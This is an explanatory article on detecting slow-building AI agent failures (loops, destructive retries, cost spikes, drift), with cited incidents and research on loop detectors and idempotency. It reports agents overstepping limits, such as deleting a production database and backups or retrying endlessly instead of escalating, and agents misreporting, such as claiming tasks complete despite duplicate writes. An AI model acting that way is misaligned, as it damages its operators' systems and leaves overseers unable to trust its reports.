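# Detecting slow-motion failures in AI agents: destructive retries, cost spikes and other harm that builds up over many steps

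## What an agent run is, and what makes a failure slow

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until the task ends or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, manage cloud servers and reconcile accounts. Some failures come from a single bad action, such as deleting the wrong database. In a slow-motion failure, the harm builds up over many actions, each of which can look acceptable on its own. Detecting one means noticing, while the agent is still working, that a series of ordinary-looking steps has started to do damage.

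*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives a clear example. A global financial-services provider had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent came upon a corrupted null value (a null marks a database field as empty), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping or passing the record to a person. Although nobody had attacked it, the agent made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other software) in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered the report for the trade news site Help Net Security, and Churchill (2026), in *One null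 value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case in detail.

Those figures work out at more than four calls a second and roughly $3 a call.

### One turn of the cycle

A run is everything an agent does on one task, from receiving the request until it stops. At each step, a surrounding program sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools it may use, and the history of the run so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as run a search, write to a database or execute a shell command. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the history, and sends the whole text, called the context, to the model again. The model keeps no other memory of the run between steps, so the context must contain everything the next decision depends on.

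In the ledger case, the tool's failure would have entered the context like any other result, and the model chose its next action with that result in its context. The basic cycle doesn't force a stop after a failure, so the run continues as long as the model picks another action and the surrounding program permits it. A single decision can also trigger several calls, and Churchill describes each correction attempt as a burst of them. These bursts probably explain the pace, since a large model seldom completes four full cycles in a second.

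A retry is another attempt at an operation that has failed. Programmers build retries into ordinary software because many faults are temporary, such as a busy server or a dropped connection, and the second attempt works. Retrying the same operation on a corrupted value achieves nothing, because the value stays corrupted until somebody repairs it. Conventional retry code usually counts attempts and stops after a few. In an agent, the model itself can choose to retry, with different arguments or a different tool each time, and a counter that only matches identical requests will miss these retries.

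Churchill argues that an agent should "fail closed", meaning it should stop and call a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve. This rule seems sound for corrupted ledger entries, but an agent often cannot know in advance which errors it can resolve, and much of its value comes from getting past the first error. Churchill also claims that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the problem, because no adversary was involved. That seems too strong, since feeding malformed records to a system before release is a routine test and might well have exposed the behaviour here.

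### What each step costs

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. *Tag every agent run before the invoice arrives* (2026), a guide to agent bills by the software vendor Guildwise HQ, separates tokens into four kinds: fresh input, cached input, output, and reasoning tokens, which the model generates while it works through a problem. Much of the fresh input in an agent run is instructions, tool definitions and file excerpts that each new call tends to send again.

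Caching reduces that expense. The provider stores the unchanged opening of a prompt and charges less when later calls reuse it. On Anthropic's platform, storing text costs 1.25 times the base input price for five minutes or twice the base price for an hour, and each later read costs a tenth of the base price. Guildwise HQ gives the example of an agent that sends the same 20,000 tokens of instructions ten times in a short session. Without a cache, the instructions cost ten times the base price of sending them once. With one write and nine reads, they cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times that price. But the discount applies only to text that stays the same. Each failed attempt adds an error message and a new idea to the context, and later calls carry that text too, so the price of a step tends to rise as a run gets longer.

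A large bill alone is poor evidence of failure. Giles Edwards-Alexander of the consultancy Thoughtworks had an agent make the same change to a program before and after he split one 17,155-line file into smaller modules. According to Convective's *5 Ways Sloppy Code Inflates Your AI Bill*, the change took 159,564 input tokens before the split and 27,360 after it. Nothing went wrong in the first run. It used nearly six times as much input because the agent had to read the whole file instead of only the relevant part.

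Telling the two situations apart requires a record of what the agent did. Telemetry is the data a system records about its own operation, such as request counts, response times, errors and token use. A trace is a narrower record that lists one run's model calls, tool calls and results in order. Guildwise HQ points out that a monthly total shows that spending rose but not which step or retry raised it. A trace of the ledger run would show an authorised agent reading a record, calling a formatter, receiving an error and trying something else. The trouble appears only in the order and number of these entries, and a reader who saw just four of them would see a program coping with bad data.

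### Three conditions

"Slow-motion failure" is a working label, and it needs a test. A failure qualifies when all of the following hold:

1. The harm accumulates over several steps.
2. A reviewer who saw any one of those steps alone could reasonably let it pass.
3. After onset, the step at which a healthy run begins to fail, there is a period in which stopping the run would still save something.

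Some notation makes the last condition exact. Let onset be at step *k*, let the run end at step *n*, and let *h*ᵢ be the harm that step *i* adds, measured in dollars, damaged records or another countable unit. The total harm is *h*ₖ + *h*ₖ₊₁ + … + *h*ₙ, and halting the run after step *j* avoids *h*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *h*ₙ. In a slow-motion failure, the record already contains some sign of trouble while that remaining harm is still worth preventing. If every call in the ledger run cost the same, halting it after the 200th call, within the first minute, would have limited spending to about $670 and avoided almost 99% of the eventual bill.

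Onset is hard to place precisely. The tool's error was ordinary and the first retry was sensible, so one person reading the trace might put onset at the second attempt and another at the tenth. That disagreement hardly matters over 15,000 calls, but in a run of twelve steps it decides whether an alarm at step six counts as early or late. Any measurement of how quickly a monitor reacts therefore depends on who marked the onset and by what rule.

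Whether a step passes inspection also depends on the inspector's rules. The ledger agent could write directly to live financial systems, and Churchill suggests that the task needed at most the power to propose changes. If a rule had barred agents from writing to billing databases, a reviewer would have rejected the first write, and that part of the harm would have become a permissions violation. Tighter permissions turn some slow failures into single steps that a simple rule can block, but they do little about the calls an agent is allowed to make.

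A failure is slow here if it builds up over many steps, however long those steps take. The ledger agent did its damage in under an hour. Convective mentions an AI task at Amazon that ran unwatched for five months and cost $1.8 million, though a consultancy's blog is weak evidence for a figure that large. Agents work at very different speeds, and one that waits overnight for a person's approval may take fewer steps in a day than another takes in a minute. A monitor or a limit can intervene between steps, however fast the agent works. Clock time matters once a person has to respond. At more than $830 a minute, an engineer who takes ten minutes to open an alert adds more than $8,300 to the cost.

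### Hard cases

On 24 April 2026 PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and its backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it deleted both in nine seconds with one API call to the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. All the harm came from one step, so this was not a slow-motion failure, and stopping the agent after those nine seconds would have saved nothing. At its average pace, the ledger agent would have made about forty calls and spent about $125 in the same time, and stopping it then would have prevented nearly all of its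 loss.

A wrong answer also falls outside the definition if the agent delivers it once and then stops. People may rely on the answer and the consequences may spread for weeks, but the run is over, so there is nothing left to interrupt. The failure does count as slow if the agent keeps working from the wrong figure, for instance by entering it in a forecast, ordering stock based on the forecast and then adjusting prices to clear the stock. Each later step follows logically from the one before, and catching the error at the forecast would prevent the mistaken order and price changes.

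The definition excludes the case of the oversized server, in which an agent starts a machine far larger than its job needs, completes the job and leaves the machine on. The bill grows every hour although the agent takes no further step. Switching the machine off would still save money, but halting the run would not help, and a trace that ends with the run contains nothing after the first mistake. The sensible check for this case is an inventory of running machines.

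Real incidents can combine a standing cost with a slow-motion failure. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent chose five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, for work that members of the DN42 community thought a $5-a-month server could handle. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating the whole installation. The operator noticed a day later, when the card charge came to $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. The idle capacity was a standing cost, while the repeated applications of the template were a slow-motion failure in the strict sense. InfoQ does not break down the bill between the two.

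Gradual drift away from the goal is also a slow failure, even when the agent repeats nothing and spends no more than usual. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow reporting job. The agent removes a time-consuming check, then shortens the period the report covers, then replaces a full count with an estimate. Each edit has a defensible reason and the job runs faster, but after twenty edits the report no longer answers its readers' question. Galletti (2026) similarly argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent working in a bank's systems can create weaknesses when it takes an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal. These weaknesses are difficult to spot in real time and can compound as the agent keeps working. Of all slow failures, drift has the start that is hardest to pinpoint, and a monitor that only counts repetitions or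 dollars will miss it.

### Why ordinary dashboards can stay normal

The failures that meet the definition fall into four patterns: loops, destructive retries, cost spikes and drift. In a loop, the agent repeats actions without learning anything new or getting closer to the goal. In a destructive retry, each further attempt at a failed operation does more damage to outside systems or data. In a cost spike, a run spends far more than comparable work normally costs, often after a poisoned input. A poisoned input is data that derails the agent, whether an attacker planted it or it was corrupted by accident. A run can combine any of these patterns, and the ledger run had at least a loop and a cost spike from a corrupted input.

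Operations teams commonly watch uptime (whether a service responds), latency (how long it takes) and error rate (the share of requests that fail). These measure the health of the services an agent calls, and a looping agent sends valid requests to healthy services that answer promptly. The formatting tool in the ledger case did fail, and a counter on that tool alone might have shown it. But if each failed formatting call comes with nine successful model calls and database reads, the run's error rate is 10%, and the company's other traffic dilutes that further. Providers generally charge for work they complete, so a bill of $50,000 suggests most of the 15,000 calls succeeded.

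Sometimes the dashboards do show such a failure. Google Cloud's advice on securing agents describes a hypothetical system-monitoring agent that malfunctions and uses up all of a server's resources by writing endlessly to a log file or calling itself without end. Latency and uptime metrics would reflect this, but only once the accumulated harm was large enough to hurt other users.

Spending dashboards measure something closer to the harm, but they can also be slow. InfoQ reports that AWS cost data lags by up to 24 hours, and the company's budget alerts use the same delayed data. The account's activity log records a machine's launch within minutes. If anyone had set an alert on that log in the DN42 case, the operator could have seen evidence of the duplicated installations most of a day before seeing the card charge. Mandiant also urges security teams to turn towards "real-time behavioral telemetry",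 which means monitoring agents' actions as they happen.

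## When repeated actions are a loop

A program can count repeated actions in a trace, but repetition alone doesn't show that an agent is stuck in a loop. Healthy agents also rerun tests, reread files and check whether a job has finished. A useful definition of a loop has to separate these calls from ones that can only return information the agent already has.

### An exact test

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of a repeated step. A step is a repeat if the agent made the same tool call earlier in the run and got the same result. Two calls count as the same even if they differ in spacing or in the order of their arguments, but the results must match byte for byte.

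Let *a*ₜ be the call at step *t*, *o*ₜ its observation, and κ the function that tidies the call's formatting. The step's signature is *x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), and step *t* is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat.

In one of their examples, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It ran the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked the server there. It later marked the server, which broke the loop.

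A test for loops should check the result of each call as well as the call itself, because the world can change between two identical calls. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 24.9% of steps repeated an earlier call and got a known result, while another 10.6% repeated an earlier call and got a new one. A test that checked only the calls would have flagged both groups, and three in ten of the flagged calls would have returned something new.

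The observation doesn't always show what a repeated action has done. A payment tool can return "OK" five times while charging a customer five times. New results don't prove progress either. When Qwen3-8B had its full history available, tasks with repeats that returned something new had twice the odds of failure of tasks without such repeats. For exact loops, the odds ratio was lower, at 1.62.

### How often agents loop

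Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. They compared agents that kept their full history with agents whose surrounding program replaced older steps with a summary once the history reached 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models, or 1,400 for the Gemini models. The failure rates below come from runs with summaries.

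| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summarised | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
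| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |

A run needed only one repeat to count as a loop, but these runs usually had many more. Looping runs of Qwen3-8B under summarisation contained 6.5 repeats on average.

Summaries increase looping partly because they can drop the record of what the agent has done. The researchers rebuilt 300 points in past runs and had Qwen3-8B choose its next action, once with its latest completed call in the context and once with that record deleted. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Keeping a record doesn't always prevent loops, however. Agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when summaries kept an explicit list of past actions, and in a quarter of the runs with ordinary summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

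Repeats also become more common as a run goes on. Under summarisation, 4.1% of the first five steps were repeats, compared with 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. Some of that rise is a selection effect, because runs that go well tend to finish early and drop out of the count.

The link with failure could have a similar explanation, since a task that is too hard for a model may cause both the loop and the failure. The training method that gives *DeLoop* its name offers a partial check. It trains the model to prefer the first later action that broke a loop over the repeated call. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of that model's loops therefore seem to have happened on tasks it would have failed anyway. Qwen3-32B's task success rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, so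 loops may make more capable models fail some tasks they could have solved. Stopping earlier would have saved money in both cases.

### Five hard examples

Suppose an agent starts a database backup and checks its status every minute. If the status tool returns "running" each time, the exact test counts every check after the first as a repeat, even though the agent is right to wait. The checks don't count as repeats if the output also includes a percentage that keeps rising. The best fix is probably to change the tool so that it returns only when the backup ends or a deadline passes. The agent then doesn't need to check every minute, which saves the cost of a model call each time.

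Rerunning tests after an edit usually doesn't count as a repeat, because the output changes. But if all 42 tests pass, the agent tidies the code, and all 42 pass again, the exact test counts a repeat even though the agent has learned that its edit broke nothing. A detector could discard old test results whenever the agent changes a file, but then it would miss an agent that makes one useless edit after another and gets the same error each time. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which tests the program around a coding agent, uses a detector that takes edits into account in a narrower way. It looks for a repeated command with a repeated failure, and for rereading the same material without making an edit. It works from the execution record and needs no model call.

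Exact matching misses an agent that keeps rewording a search that finds nothing, since each query is a new call. Flagging near-duplicates too would catch many calls that are ordinary probing. Chen and colleagues counted repeat calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the result was identical or the arguments had changed only slightly. These calls appeared in 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's full-history tasks, and tasks that contained them were less likely to fail (odds ratio 0.68). For searches, a narrower rule seems better, such as counting how many times in a row a tool has returned nothing, whatever the query.

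The exact test easily catches an agent alternating between two actions (A, B, A, B) if the results stay the same, because it compares each step with every earlier one and flags the second A as a repeat. A rule that requires consecutive repeats can miss this pattern. For example, the coding agent OpenHands, as Chen and colleagues describe it, flags an action that returns the same observation four times in a row, and that rule alone would never detect alternation. *CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, has a separate check for cycles that covers at least the eight latest actions. Alternation may be a bad sign even when the results differ. In CodeGym, tasks where the agent switched an argument back and forth within three calls had about three times the odds of failure, but this estimate is uncertain because only 3.3% of tasks, or about ten in 300,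 showed the pattern.

Exact matching misses a loop when the error message includes a timestamp. "Connection refused at 14:02:07" and "Connection refused at 14:02:09" differ by one byte, so exact matching treats every attempt as new. A detector can strip times and request numbers before it compares messages if someone has written rules for each tool's output. Otherwise it has to count similar observations as repeats.

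### Matching by similarity

Matching by similarity catches more loops than exact matching but also wrongly flags more useful work. Chen and colleagues treated two observations as the same if they were at least 90% alike, which found 9% more training examples than exact matching. But the model trained on those examples solved 20.0% of tasks, compared with 25.9% for the model trained on exact repeats, which suggests that the looser rule had labelled some useful calls as loops.

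George, Ray and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. They built an agent system at IBM that answers questions about the stock market, collected 1,575 runs and labelled 57 of them as bad cycles, in which the agent had either hit its recursion limit or regenerated information it already had. One detector looked for sequences of operations that recurred unusually often. Another turned each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flagged pairs of outputs whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

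The similarity detector found 52 of the 57 bad cycles, but it also flagged 267 of the 1,518 other runs, a false-alarm rate of almost 18%. Only 16% of its alarms were correct. Many of the false alarms came from agents that fetched one company's share price history and then another's. Long tables of daily prices have similar vectors even when the prices are very different, so these agents seemed to be repeating themselves.

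Requiring both signs worked much better. The combined detector first looked for a recurring sequence and then checked whether the outputs were similar. It found 86% of the bad cycles (about 49), and 62% of its alarms were correct. It raised about 30 false alarms, affecting 2% of the runs without a bad cycle. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same runs on which they measured these results, so the detector would probably do worse in a new application.

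Such scores can be much lower on other data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) later rebuilt the method with a simpler, word-based measure of similarity. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. Recurring calls scored 0.570, similarity 0.660 and the two together 0.670. However, the study was about omissions, where an agent leaves work undone. Its result is a reason not to use a loop detector as a general failure detector, but it provides little evidence about how well the method finds loops.

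A language model can also supply the second check. In *CANDID*, a fixed rule picks out repetitive actions, and the agent's own model then uses the task, the current screenshot and the recent steps to judge whether the run is making progress. This could avoid mistaking an agent that is waiting for a backup for one that is stuck. The weakness is that the same model that got into the loop is also judging it.

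### A working detector, step by step

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a much simpler detector in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The developers added it after they saw agents make the same call over and over, for instance to read a file that didn't exist. It works like this:

1. Before a tool call runs, the program computes a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments with MD5, a function that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and different texts almost always give different ones.
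2. The program adds the fingerprint to a list of the 20 latest calls, and the oldest drops off.
3. If a fingerprint appears three times or more, the program puts a warning into the context and skips the tool call.
4. If the same fingerprint comes back after the warning, the program pauses and asks the user to choose "Allow" or "Break". "Allow" lets the call through once. "Break" adds guidance to the context and resets the loop.

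The trace below is an invented one, in which an agent is repairing a program that handles dates.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Count in list | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run tests | 2 failures | 1 | run |
| 2 | read dates.yml | file not found | 1 | run |
| 3 | read dates.yml | file not found | 2 | run |
| 4 | edit dates.py, first change | saved | 1 | run |
| 5 | run tests | 1 failure | 2 | run |
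| 6 | search "date offset" | no results | 1 | run |
| 7 | search "offset for dates" | no results | 1 | run |
| 8 | read dates.yml | – | 3 | warn and skip |
| 9 | edit dates.py, second change | saved | 1 | run |
| 10 | run tests | – | 3 | warn and skip |

The warning at step 8 is correct, although the exact test would have flagged the same problem at step 3. The detector allows the reworded search at step 7. The warning at step 10 is a false alarm, and it does harm because the agent has just changed the code and the detector withholds the result that would show whether the change worked. If the agent tries again, a person has to approve the test.

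The mistake happens because the fingerprint leaves out the observation. The program checks each call before running it, so that it can stop a third attempt that might do damage, and at that point the call has no result to include. But the results of earlier attempts are available. A better rule would skip a call only if its previous two attempts had returned the same result. In this trace, that rule would still stop step 8, after two identical errors, but it would let step 10 run, because the number of failures had dropped from two to one.

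Bui's pseudocode differs from his description. It pauses for approval without warning first, and it checks the highest count anywhere in the list. If it were run as written, the three attempts to read dates.yml would also hold up the harmless edit at step 9, unless the pause clears the list.

The length of the list also limits which cycles the detector can catch. A cycle of *k* different calls starts its third round at call 2*k* + 1, so a cycle of two calls (A, B, A, B) triggers the detector at the fifth call and a cycle of nine triggers it at the nineteenth. A cycle of ten never triggers it, because the first round has begun to drop off the list by the time the third starts. Like any counter of identical requests, the detector also misses retries with slightly changed arguments.

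Catching a loop doesn't necessarily end it. Bui argues that a model can ignore a warning but cannot get past a real halt, and the CodeGym results support the first claim. Reminding Qwen3-8B when it got stuck left the share of looping runs almost unchanged, at 58.7%. Refusing duplicate calls and returning the earlier result stopped most duplicates from running, but the agent still proposed one in 71.3% of tasks and used slightly more tokens than before. By contrast, in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the analysis of DNA-sequencing data, a reminder ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Those agents had finished their work but kept going, and the reminder made them write a summary. That kind of loop is probably easier to end than one in which the agent still has to find a way to solve the task.

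### Loops between two agents

All these detectors read one agent's trace, and some loops don't appear there. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, chat access and server for two weeks, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. In one case study, someone who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question.

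The agents kept answering each other. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Accounts differ on how long this lasted. The project's web report says it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. Another version of the study says it ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The shorter figure seems more reliable because the web report includes a date, an ending and links to the logs, but it gives no token count. Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is under 300 an hour, which would trigger few spending alerts.

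Neither agent's trace would show a repeat. Ash received a new message each time and wrote a new reply, as a helpful agent normally does. To detect the loop, a monitor has to join the two traces and track which message answered which. The number of replies since a person last took part would be a useful measure, but it needs care. The researchers designed the experiment after an owner saw two agents replying to each other without end and shut one of them down. A user had in fact been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

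In another attempt in the same case study, the loop ran outside the agents. A researcher asked Ash to update a file with the time of its last check and to watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems but left both scripts running. The scripts' repeated checks were not tool calls, so a monitor that read only Ash's trace would not have counted them.

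Existing lists of failures handle such cases poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents with separate owners and private data, leaves out step repetition on the grounds that it requires a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent holds its own context. That claim is too strong, because the CodeGym agents worked alone and repeated themselves constantly, and Ash and Flux looped across two separate contexts.

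### How common loops are among failures

MAST, a 2025 study, sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, using more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. Step repetition was the most common type, at 15.7%, followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, at 13.2%, and failing to recognize when to stop, at 12.4%, according to Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. The figure for repetition may understate how common loops are, because an agent that fails to recognize when to stop will often end up in one.

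## Retries that do damage each time

Destructive retries do damage, such as taking a customer's money, whereas a repeated search only wastes a step. Destructive retries take two forms. In the first, the agent repeats an action that already worked. For example, it may charge a customer twice because the reply to its first payment request never arrived. In the second, the agent makes a series of attempts, each broader or more forceful than the last. An agent that can't delete one folder might try to delete the parent folder, and then override the protection that blocked it.

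Duplicate retries are easier to count than escalating ones. Each duplicate does about as much harm as the one before, and the test for a repeat will find duplicates if their replies match. An escalating series may contain no two matching calls, and its last step can do more harm than all the others together.

### Idempotence

An operation is idempotent if doing it many times has the same effect as doing it once. If *f*(*s*) is the state after running the operation from state *s*, then *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). Setting a support ticket to "closed" is idempotent because repeating the call leaves the ticket closed. Charging a card $50 is not, because five calls charge it $250.

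Small differences in wording can determine whether a command is idempotent. "Delete backup 14" is idempotent, but "delete the oldest backup" removes another backup each time it runs. An idempotent command can still do harm. Deleting the customer table has the same effect whether it's done once or ten times, and a series of commands can escalate even if each one is idempotent.

A service can make an operation safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without running the operation again.

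*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives an exact rule for when a retry is justified. Either the retry must carry a valid key that protects that same operation, or everything the agent has seen must rule out the possibility that the first attempt has taken effect or still could.

A search that returns "not found" doesn't meet that standard, because the first attempt may still be running or may have finished without appearing in the search yet. In either case, a retry without a key creates a duplicate. If the agent retries and the first attempt turns out to have failed, Liu and colleagues still count the retry as unjustified, because the agent was only lucky.

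### Why an agent tries again

A timeout is the hardest case, because the agent cannot tell whether its request took effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on routine business tasks using six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made the services fail in controlled ways. Every instruction required each action to happen exactly once, and a hidden ledger recorded what took effect.

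When a write had gone through and only the reply was missing, six leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the original request was still on its way, the leading models created a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Typically they checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original arrived.

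Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within time *T* if the first request never ran, and a new record takes time λ to become visible. If the first request is instead slow and takes effect only after more than *T* + λ, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it sends the second request. It will therefore send that request in both cases, which creates a duplicate when the first request was only slow.

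Waiting before checking helps if someone knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. With delays anywhere between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right. Idempotency keys did better and required no wait. When every write accepted a key, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

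A check that misses slow requests can be worse than no check. The leading models were tested on writes that had taken effect despite an error and had no protection against repetition. They duplicated 28% of these writes when they could look them up in an up-to-date record, but only 13% when they couldn't look them up at all. When they had no way to check, they asked a human operator in 87% of episodes.

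Agents checked less often in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests them on systems that change as they work. They received an ambiguous reply in 310 episodes but called a designated checking tool before repeating the operation in only 60 of them. In some of the other 250, the agent may have checked another way or stopped instead of retrying. Agents reached the goal in 22.5% of episodes with ambiguous replies, compared with 39% in the baseline condition.

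Agents also retry permanent errors, as the ledger agent did when it kept trying to correct a value that no retry could fix. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends classifying each failure before any retry, and warns that retrying every failure alike delays help from the person who could resolve it. Li's agents created duplicates in only 0.4% of episodes with explicit errors, such as "busy, try later" or a message that a field had a new name. When a write had worked but the service returned a vague internal error, the leading models duplicated it 8% of the time and the weaker ones 47%. Clearer error messages would probably prevent many of these retries.

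Retrying after a permanent error damages data when the operation changes something before it fails. If a tool creates an invoice and then rejects a malformed tax number, every attempt can leave another unfinished invoice behind.

An agent may also mistake partial success for failure. If a request to insert 100 rows times out after the first 50, sending all 100 again duplicates half of them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) uses a task in which an agent creates a customer record, sets it to active and sends exactly one welcome message. If the last reply is lost and the agent starts again, the customer receives two messages. A careless check can make the opposite error and mistake partial success for completion, for example when an invoice row exists but lacks an amount. The paper's checker therefore compares the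 required fields, and it can return "unknown" as well as true or false.

Finally, the agent may have no record of its earlier attempt, which made repeats far more common in the CodeGym experiments. If the attempt was a write, the agent may also have lost the idempotency key. In Li's tests of slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate, but both retries with a newly invented key did.

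An agent can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid key alongside an invalid one. The model recovered safely in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key" and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two other OpenAI models recovered safely every time.

One remedy is to have the surrounding program make the keys. Mansoor and colleagues compute each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window, so the program can rebuild the key when it is no longer in the agent's context. The time window is a weak point because a retry just after it ends gets a new key, and two identical payments that were both intended would count as one if they fell inside the same window.

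The agent's final report is little help in detecting duplicates. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain.

### How stacked retries multiply

The software that carries a request often retries it automatically, in addition to any retries by the model, and the agent may never see the failure. When Li added a standard client setting that retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

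Several layers can each have such a rule. Suppose an agent calls a booking tool, the tool calls an internal service, and the service writes to a database. If the agent, the tool and the service each make up to four attempts, and every attempt starts a new set in the layer below, the database can receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. The programming course awesome-everything attributes this example to Google's handbook on reliability. With *d* layers and up to *a* attempts in each, the maximum is *a*ᵈ. The first try counts as an attempt, so a setting of "three retries" usually means *a* = 4.

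The danger is easy to miss in testing because the number of attempts stays low until almost every attempt fails. If each database attempt fails independently with probability *p*, and all layers stop at the first success, the expected number of attempts is (1 − *p*⁶⁴) / (1 − *p*).

| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected attempts, one layer of up to 4 | Expected attempts, three layers of up to 4 |
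|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

A trace of the agent's tool calls would contain only four entries, although the database received 64 requests. If the database had carried out each write and only the replies were missing, it could contain 64 bookings instead of one.

Agents can also multiply requests by working in parallel. A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that turns one user request into dozens of simultaneous tool calls, all subject to the same user's rate limit. The first few use up the allowance, and the service refuses the rest. The agent's retries then use up the allowance again, so none of the work gets done.

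### Outages that outlast their cause

When many callers retry at once, the extra traffic can overload the service they are waiting for. Engineers call this a retry storm. It is a kind of cascading failure, which Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines as a failure that grows over time through positive feedback.

For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 600, with each caller trying a request up to four times. A network fault lasting ten seconds makes every request fail, and the retries push the load towards 2,400 a second. When the network recovers, the service has a long queue. By the time it answers a request, the caller has given up and sent another, so the service spends its capacity on answers nobody is waiting for and stays overloaded even though the network works again.

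This is a metastable failure, one that persists after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, gave a common framework for such outages, which engineers had known under many names. Brooker (2021) quotes the paper's argument that the root cause is the "sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger". In the example, the outage continues even after the network is repaired. Stopping the retries would end it, because the load would fall back to 600 a second and the queue would drain.

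Stacked retries are dangerous because they lower the rate of new requests a system can safely handle. In the same example, with up to four attempts per request, the load can't exceed 1,000 attempts a second as long as fewer than 250 new requests arrive each second. If each request can be attempted up to 64 times, the safe level drops to about 15 new requests a second.

Huang (2022) counted 21 metastable failures in a survey of more than 600 public incident reports. They most commonly lasted four to ten hours. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a 2025 paper from Amazon staff, lists both retry storms and extra work from error handling as effects that can keep an outage going. Agents could add both kinds of load. After an error, an agent often reads logs, lists records or tries another route, and some of those calls may go to the failing service.

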